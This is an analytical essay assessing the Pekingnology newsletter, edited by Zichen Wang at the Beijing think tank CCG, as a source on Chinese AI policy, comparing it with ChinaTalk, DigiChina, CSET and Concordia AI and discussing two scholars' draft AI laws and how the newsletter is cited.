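Zichen Wang does not say whether the agreement that keeps him as editor lets CCG veto a post, or who would keep the newsletter and its subscribers if he left. CCG's disclaimer that it takes no position on the contents does not rule out influence, since a publisher can decline to endorse an article that it has asked for. The East is Read, which CCG owns outright, carries almost the same disclaimer on its About page, so the wording looks standard and offers Pekingnology no special protection.

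The editor's promotion to deputy secretary-general matters more than the disclaimer. He serves under CCG's two founders, Wang Huiyao, its president, and Lu Miao, its secretary-general. As a senior officer, he has a stake in CCG's reputation, official approvals and income, so CCG need not interfere with his editing. But he openly states his post, his years at Xinhua and CCG's paid work for public bodies. Wang Huiyao's English biography was less open about the United Front Work Department. Pekingnology's About page does not mention the WRSA or the dispute over CCG's independence, so new readers learn who employs the editor but not why anyone would object.

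CCG's ties to the party-state probably affect the accuracy of the translations least. Readers of Chinese could catch a deliberate distortion, and the newsletter would then lose the foreign readers who make it valuable to CCG. The known errors in dates and names help neither CCG nor the Party.

The choice of texts is much more open to influence, and some choices plainly serve the publisher. Pekingnology's *Role of returnee students in education, technological development, and opening up* praises CCG's research on returnees, the people the WRSA exists to organise. It mentions that Wang Yang, then Party secretary of Guangdong province, personally recommended a CCG book on the subject, and it credits CCG with advancing the study of international talent. Wang Huiyao's position probably also helps explain his bylines among the AI posts. Think tanks everywhere promote themselves in this way, and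 readers can spot it by looking for CCG's name.

A preference for texts that suit CCG's outlook would be harder to see, and knowing a text's original audience helps only a little. Grünberg and Stec warn that a message written for foreigners is more likely to be "deliberately curated", but their warning is about how authors write and doesn't cover how an editor selects texts. Cai Fang's essay was meant for Party officials, but the editor picked it for foreign readers.

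Semafor's arrangement with CCG had the same weakness. Semafor's chief executive, Justin Smith, promised "100% editorial and commercial control", yet CCG was to invite the Chinese speakers and get permission for them to appear. Semafor therefore had no say over who was left out, even though it could edit everything the speakers said.

Pekingnology existed for more than two years before it moved to CCG, so a comparison of posts from before and after October 2022 could test for such a preference. If the move changed the selection, the later posts should cover fewer awkward subjects or include more texts on CCG's favourite themes, such as exchanges with America and openness to foreign talent. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would have to account for China abandoning its zero-Covid policy two months after the move, when the subjects of Chinese debate also changed. The 2026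 posts on freezing villages and on SHEIN's treatment of the media suggest that CCG has not confined the newsletter to safe subjects.

The framing of the AI posts gives mixed evidence of CCG's influence. The editors introduced Xue Lan's *People's Daily* interview with the planned talks between China and the United States. This suits a think tank whose work depends on dialogue between the two countries, but it also suits American readers, who were already following the talks, so the introduction cannot show which motive counted. Elsewhere the editors have made Chinese authors sound bolder towards their own government than the originals do, whereas a publisher anxious to please officials would have toned them down. Examples are Cai's unconditional pension and the questions that "China Must Clarify".

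Zichen Wang's position at CCG matters most for his own commentary, where he writes as an officer of an organisation with interests in some of his subjects. He also invites readers to reply to the newsletter if they want to engage with CCG, and The East is Read offers "bespoke advice and research", so the newsletters help to bring in business. An analyst who quotes him on Chinese think tanks, exchanges with America or CCG itself should therefore give his CCG title along with the newsletter's name. The title matters much less when he criticises the science reporting in the *South China Morning Post*, and readers can check his argument against the articles he discusses.

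## How analysts use it beside ChinaTalk, DigiChina, CSET and Concordia AI

An analyst who distrusts Pekingnology's choice of texts can compare it with the choices made by ChinaTalk, DigiChina, CSET and Concordia AI, which also publish in English and cover many of the same AI topics. Of the four, only Concordia AI works from Beijing, as Pekingnology does.

### What each source publishes

Jordan Schneider started ChinaTalk as a translation newsletter, so its origins resemble Pekingnology's. An early version of ChinaTalk's home page advertised articles "from Chinese media about tech, business, and political economy". According to *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025), an annotated reading list for newcomers, it now carries mainly commentary by Schneider and guests. One recommended piece is a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China is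 racing to build artificial general intelligence. The debate is a good way to learn the arguments, but an analyst who wants to quote a Chinese official has to follow its links.

DigiChina is a project at Stanford University, where its editor-in-chief, Graham Webster, is a research scholar (Hendrix, 2025, *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*). It translates laws and plans and invites specialists to comment on them. Its translations of China's Data Security Law and of one draft AI law include the Chinese text, so a bilingual reader can check any line.

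CSET, at Georgetown University in Washington, mostly translates documents from the Chinese state, the Party and institutions linked to them. It also publishes its own research, which has a more mixed reputation. Wagner and colleagues argue that a 2022 CSET report on advanced AI in China misdescribes the research at some large laboratories and treats many separate actors as a single "China" with one aim.

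Concordia AI summarises more than it translates. In its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), most policy items open with the facts and close with a paragraph headed "Implications", so readers can easily tell the report from the opinion. One item covers a speech at Davos in which Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI links to the speech in both languages. It adds that top officials have rarely applied the term to specific risks, and that in finance its use accompanied concrete government action. MIRI quotes the same speech without this background, which a translation alone would also leave out.

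Concordia AI also takes part in the debate it reports. One issue of its newsletter came out late because staff were busy with the Paris AI summit, and its *Special Edition* (2025) mentions the safety forum that Concordia AI hosted at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. An organisation that works on AI safety in China has reason to notice encouraging signs there, but it also reports discouraging ones, such as the absence of AI safety from the government's 2025 work report.

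| Source | Run from | Main AI material | Chinese original | Added comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pekingnology | CCG, Beijing | Speeches, essays and interviews in translation; Wang's commentary | Linked, at least in some posts | Introduction and notes |
| ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider, United States | Analysis and interviews | Seldom applies | Most of the content |
| DigiChina | Stanford University | Laws and plans in translation; expert forums | Printed with some translations | Substantial, under named authors |
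| CSET | Georgetown University | State and Party documents in translation; separate research reports | Archived copy | Short introduction, translator's notes |
| Concordia AI | Beijing | News digests and longer reports on AI safety | Linked for some items | A paragraph after most policy items |

An archived copy is more reliable than a link because Chinese web pages disappear. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) cites ten pages with Chinese titles, nine of them as archived copies. If Pekingnology links to a WeChat post that the author or a censor later deletes, Pekingnology's English version may be the only one still available to foreign readers.

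Funding is harder to compare. Wang outlines CCG's sources of income, but DigiChina's home page names no funder. The question of who pays for Pekingnology also applies to the other sources.

Pekingnology, a translation project at CCG, was more active in 2026 than DigiChina, its counterpart at Stanford. Pekingnology published 11 posts on AI after 2 August. In June, the newest dated item on DigiChina's home page was a study of Chinese open-weight models from December 2025. ChinaTalk, CSET and Concordia AI were all publishing on Chinese AI in 2025.

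### Two draft laws and an adviser's opinions

In 2023 China's State Council announced it would work towards an AI law, and two groups of scholars then wrote their own drafts. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released one that August. Concordia AI led the translation, DigiChina published it, and five specialists discussed the draft in Webster and Zhou's *Forum* (2023).

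The draft centres on a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit to develop or release. Other AI activities would only have to be registered with the authorities. Developers of foundation models, the large models on which many applications run, would need an independent body made up mainly of outsiders to report on them every year. Articles 25 and 50 call for human oversight and technical measures to keep AI under human control, even when a system operates autonomously.

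The specialists read this draft differently. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI takes its provisions on foundation models and human control as further evidence that Chinese and foreign experts are converging on the risks of advanced AI. Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, likes the draft because it does not resemble Western open letters about AI catastrophe, which she thinks distract from present harms. She describes the negative list as covering firms and services that are "off-limits", whereas Zhou and two other contributors describe a system of permits. Readers with a full translation can settle that disagreement in a few minutes by checking the text, which is the main advantage of a translation over commentary.

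Agreement between these sources can be weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people contribute to more than one of them. Wagner and colleagues list Zhou and Hunter Dorwart among the translators of the draft, and both later commented on it at DigiChina. Another of the translators, Ben Murphy, has co-written CSET reports.

CSET published the other draft, by Zhang Linghan and colleagues, in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. It provides an archived copy of the Chinese and a three-sentence introduction, which highlights liability for misuse and the use of copyrighted material to train models. The translator's notes explain more. Article 2 extends the law to some activities "outside" the People's Republic, and a note explains that the Chinese word literally means outside the borders of the mainland, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and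 Taiwan as well as foreign countries. A lawyer in Hong Kong who had only the English sentence could easily misjudge which half of the article applied.

CSET is less careful about the draft's status. Its introduction calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", and its subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", sounds as if the government had written a bill and asked scholars for comments. Wagner and colleagues stress that both drafts are unofficial and call this one a "Scholar Suggestion Draft", meaning one that scholars suggest. The Chinese label, *xuezhe jianyi gao* (学者建议稿), supports their version. CSET's translation is the most carefully documented of the group, but it leaves English readers unsure who wrote the draft, a problem that Pekingnology's introductions mostly avoid.

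Neither draft shows whether China will pass such a law. Webster recalls that scholars at the same academy drafted a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request. The effort stalled for years, and little of their draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. By March 2025 the legislature was promising only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI concluded that an overarching law "appears distant".

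An analyst who wants to know whether China will require companies to keep advanced AI under human control can find a possible wording for the duty in the academy's draft, along with a permit system that could enforce it. The DigiChina forum identifies the draft's main gap, which is that it does not specify how regulators would decide what goes on the list. Concordia AI's newsletter reports whether there is a timetable. In the interview in Pekingnology, Xue Lan, a prominent government adviser, tells the Party's newspaper that loss of control worries him most. It would be a mistake to quote him on what companies must do, since the interview does not cover the law. It would also be a mistake to quote the draft on what the leadership fears, because an article in a draft law cannot show how much anyone in Beijing cares about it.

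### Citing, quoting, recommending and reprinting

People who use Pekingnology may rely on it for very different things. The simplest use is citing a translation. Wagner and colleagues list its 2021 English version of a speech by Xi Jinping on science and technology. They advise readers with no experience of Party documents to skip it, but value it as a comprehensive outline of Xi's thinking. They don't warn readers about the publisher, which is reasonable for a speech whose author and purpose are obvious.

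*A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals*, an October 2023 interview from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Wang as a commentator. CSIS's Scott Kennedy introduces him as a "rising star amongst Chinese public intellectuals", and they discuss US-China relations and how Chinese think tanks try to influence policy. Wang gives his own opinions, with the newsletter serving as his credentials, and he speaks about think tanks as an employee of one. The State Department had invited him to America that autumn, despite its earlier designation of Xinhua.

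Recommendations of Pekingnology are warmer and involve less checking. Sinica Podcast's *Sinica Unscripted* (2024) calls the newsletter "amazing" and then interviews its editor, Wang, about his approach to publishing it and about an upcoming Party meeting. The China-Britain Business Council, a trade body, includes Pekingnology in its *10 essential China newsletters* and describes the newsletter's translations from state media as a "useful bellwether for public opinion and policy directions". State media are a decent guide to policy but a poor guide to public opinion, because their editors print what the Party wants the public to think.

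CBBC also calls Wang a senior Xinhua reporter, a job he left in October 2022. Its list is undated but mentions coverage of "a 2021 doping scandal", probably the case of the Chinese swimmers that became public in April 2024. If so, its description of Wang was about 18 months out of date, and British companies were reading an endorsement that did not mention CCG.

Reprinting a post in order to criticise it is rarer. Barmé's republication of the essay on silos is the clear example, so counting it as an endorsement would be wrong.

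In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese researchers had connected chatbots from Baidu and iFlytek to military applications, and Baidu's share price fell sharply. Wang and Jia published a rebuttal in Pekingnology, arguing that the researchers' paper showed no such connection. Wagner and colleagues include the rebuttal in their section on military AI, but warn that the source has "close ties to the party-state" and so a vested interest in defending Baidu.

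The compilers still consider the argument and find some merit in it. In their view, the researchers did try to make militarily useful agents by prompting the chatbots, but the chatbots seemed to be advising on military situations, and the researchers had not built them into systems that fire weapons. Both the newspaper and Pekingnology are therefore partly right. The warning is the closest thing to published criticism of a Pekingnology post on AI. The compilers handled the post sensibly, because they took its source as a reason to examine the argument more closely.

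### Wang's claims about influence

Wang writes that Pekingnology has the most overseas subscribers and "the greatest influence" among English-language newsletters based in mainland China. That ranking excludes newsletters published elsewhere, such as Bill Bishop's Sinocism, which CBBC quotes as claiming a community of nearly 100,000. CSIS gave Pekingnology's readership as nearly 12,000 subscribers in October 2023. The two figures may come from different dates, but the gap is wide. Wang offers no measure of influence that would allow a comparison with his rivals.

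He also writes that CBBC recommended Pekingnology as "No.2" among the ten newsletters it listed. CBBC did not number the list, but Pekingnology comes second on the page, after a weekly on Chinese consumers. A briefing on luxury goods comes fourth and Sinocism sixth, so the order is unlikely to be a ranking of influence.

Wang also offers as evidence a spreadsheet that he compiled with ChatGPT's help and continues to update. It lists occasions since 2021 when media, governments, think tanks and others "cited, quoted, referenced, recommended, or republished" Pekingnology, The East is Read or their editors. Its entries are useful leads, and a long list of real ones would be good evidence of reach.

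A count of Pekingnology's mentions would be poor evidence of its reliability. The categories give a hostile reprint, such as Barmé's, the same weight as a recommendation, and an interview with Wang the same weight as a citation of a translated speech. The count also misses analysts who looked at a post and decided against using it. Many who do quote a translation cannot read the original, so a hundred such citations may include no check of the English. ChatGPT can also misattribute or invent a reference, so someone has to open each entry before counting it. Even a genuine entry can be overstated, as with the "No.2" claim.

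A better test would compare a sample of posts line by line with the Chinese originals. Even a small sample would help, since errors remained in the speech that Xue Lan reviewed himself.

### Citations in four works on Chinese AI

Four works on Chinese AI policy give a rough idea of which sources specialists use: MIRI's brief, the reading list, Carnegie's paper on the DeepSeek era, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), also from Carnegie.

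| Work | Cites, among the five sources |
|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues, June 2025 | DigiChina, at least |
| Carnegie Endowment, July 2025 | DigiChina, CSET, Concordia AI |
| Wagner and colleagues, August 2025 | All five |
| MIRI, July 2026 | DigiChina, Concordia AI |

Only the reading list is known to cite Pekingnology, twice, for Xi's speech and the Baidu rebuttal. Its compilers leave the newsletter out of their separate lists of key resources and translation resources. They also leave DigiChina out of both lists, despite citing it repeatedly elsewhere, so the omission need not mean they distrust Pekingnology.

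The Carnegie Endowment's July paper has 92 notes, and at least 91 of them mention neither Pekingnology nor ChinaTalk. It cites DigiChina three times, for two translations and an expert forum, and CSET three times, twice for statistical studies. For the text of regulations, it relies mostly on China Law Translate, a specialist site it cites six times. It cites Sinocism for Xi's remarks to a Politburo study session on AI. Pekingnology has also translated Xi, so it might have been cited for this kind of material.

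MIRI had an even more obvious chance to use Pekingnology, which had published a transcript of Senator Sanders's panel. MIRI's brief quotes Xue Lan and Zeng Yi from that panel but cites the video. This was the right decision, since both men spoke in English and a recording is better evidence than a transcript.

Specialists who read Chinese need a translator less. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents. They noticed, for example, that the English name of China's AI safety institute puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. They also used English-language analysis, including DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* Such researchers could find a text through Pekingnology and then cite the Chinese original, so footnotes probably understate how much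 specialists use the newsletter.

These four works are a very small sample, and they are not independent. Two come from Carnegie, and MIRI cites one of those. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the June paper, and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI both commented on a draft of the reading list. Other AI analyses may well cite Pekingnology, and Wang's spreadsheet would be a good place to start looking for them.

A bigger problem is that all four works came out before Pekingnology's run of AI posts began in August 2026, so they could not have cited those posts. Reports on Chinese AI from autumn 2026 onwards would be a much fairer test.
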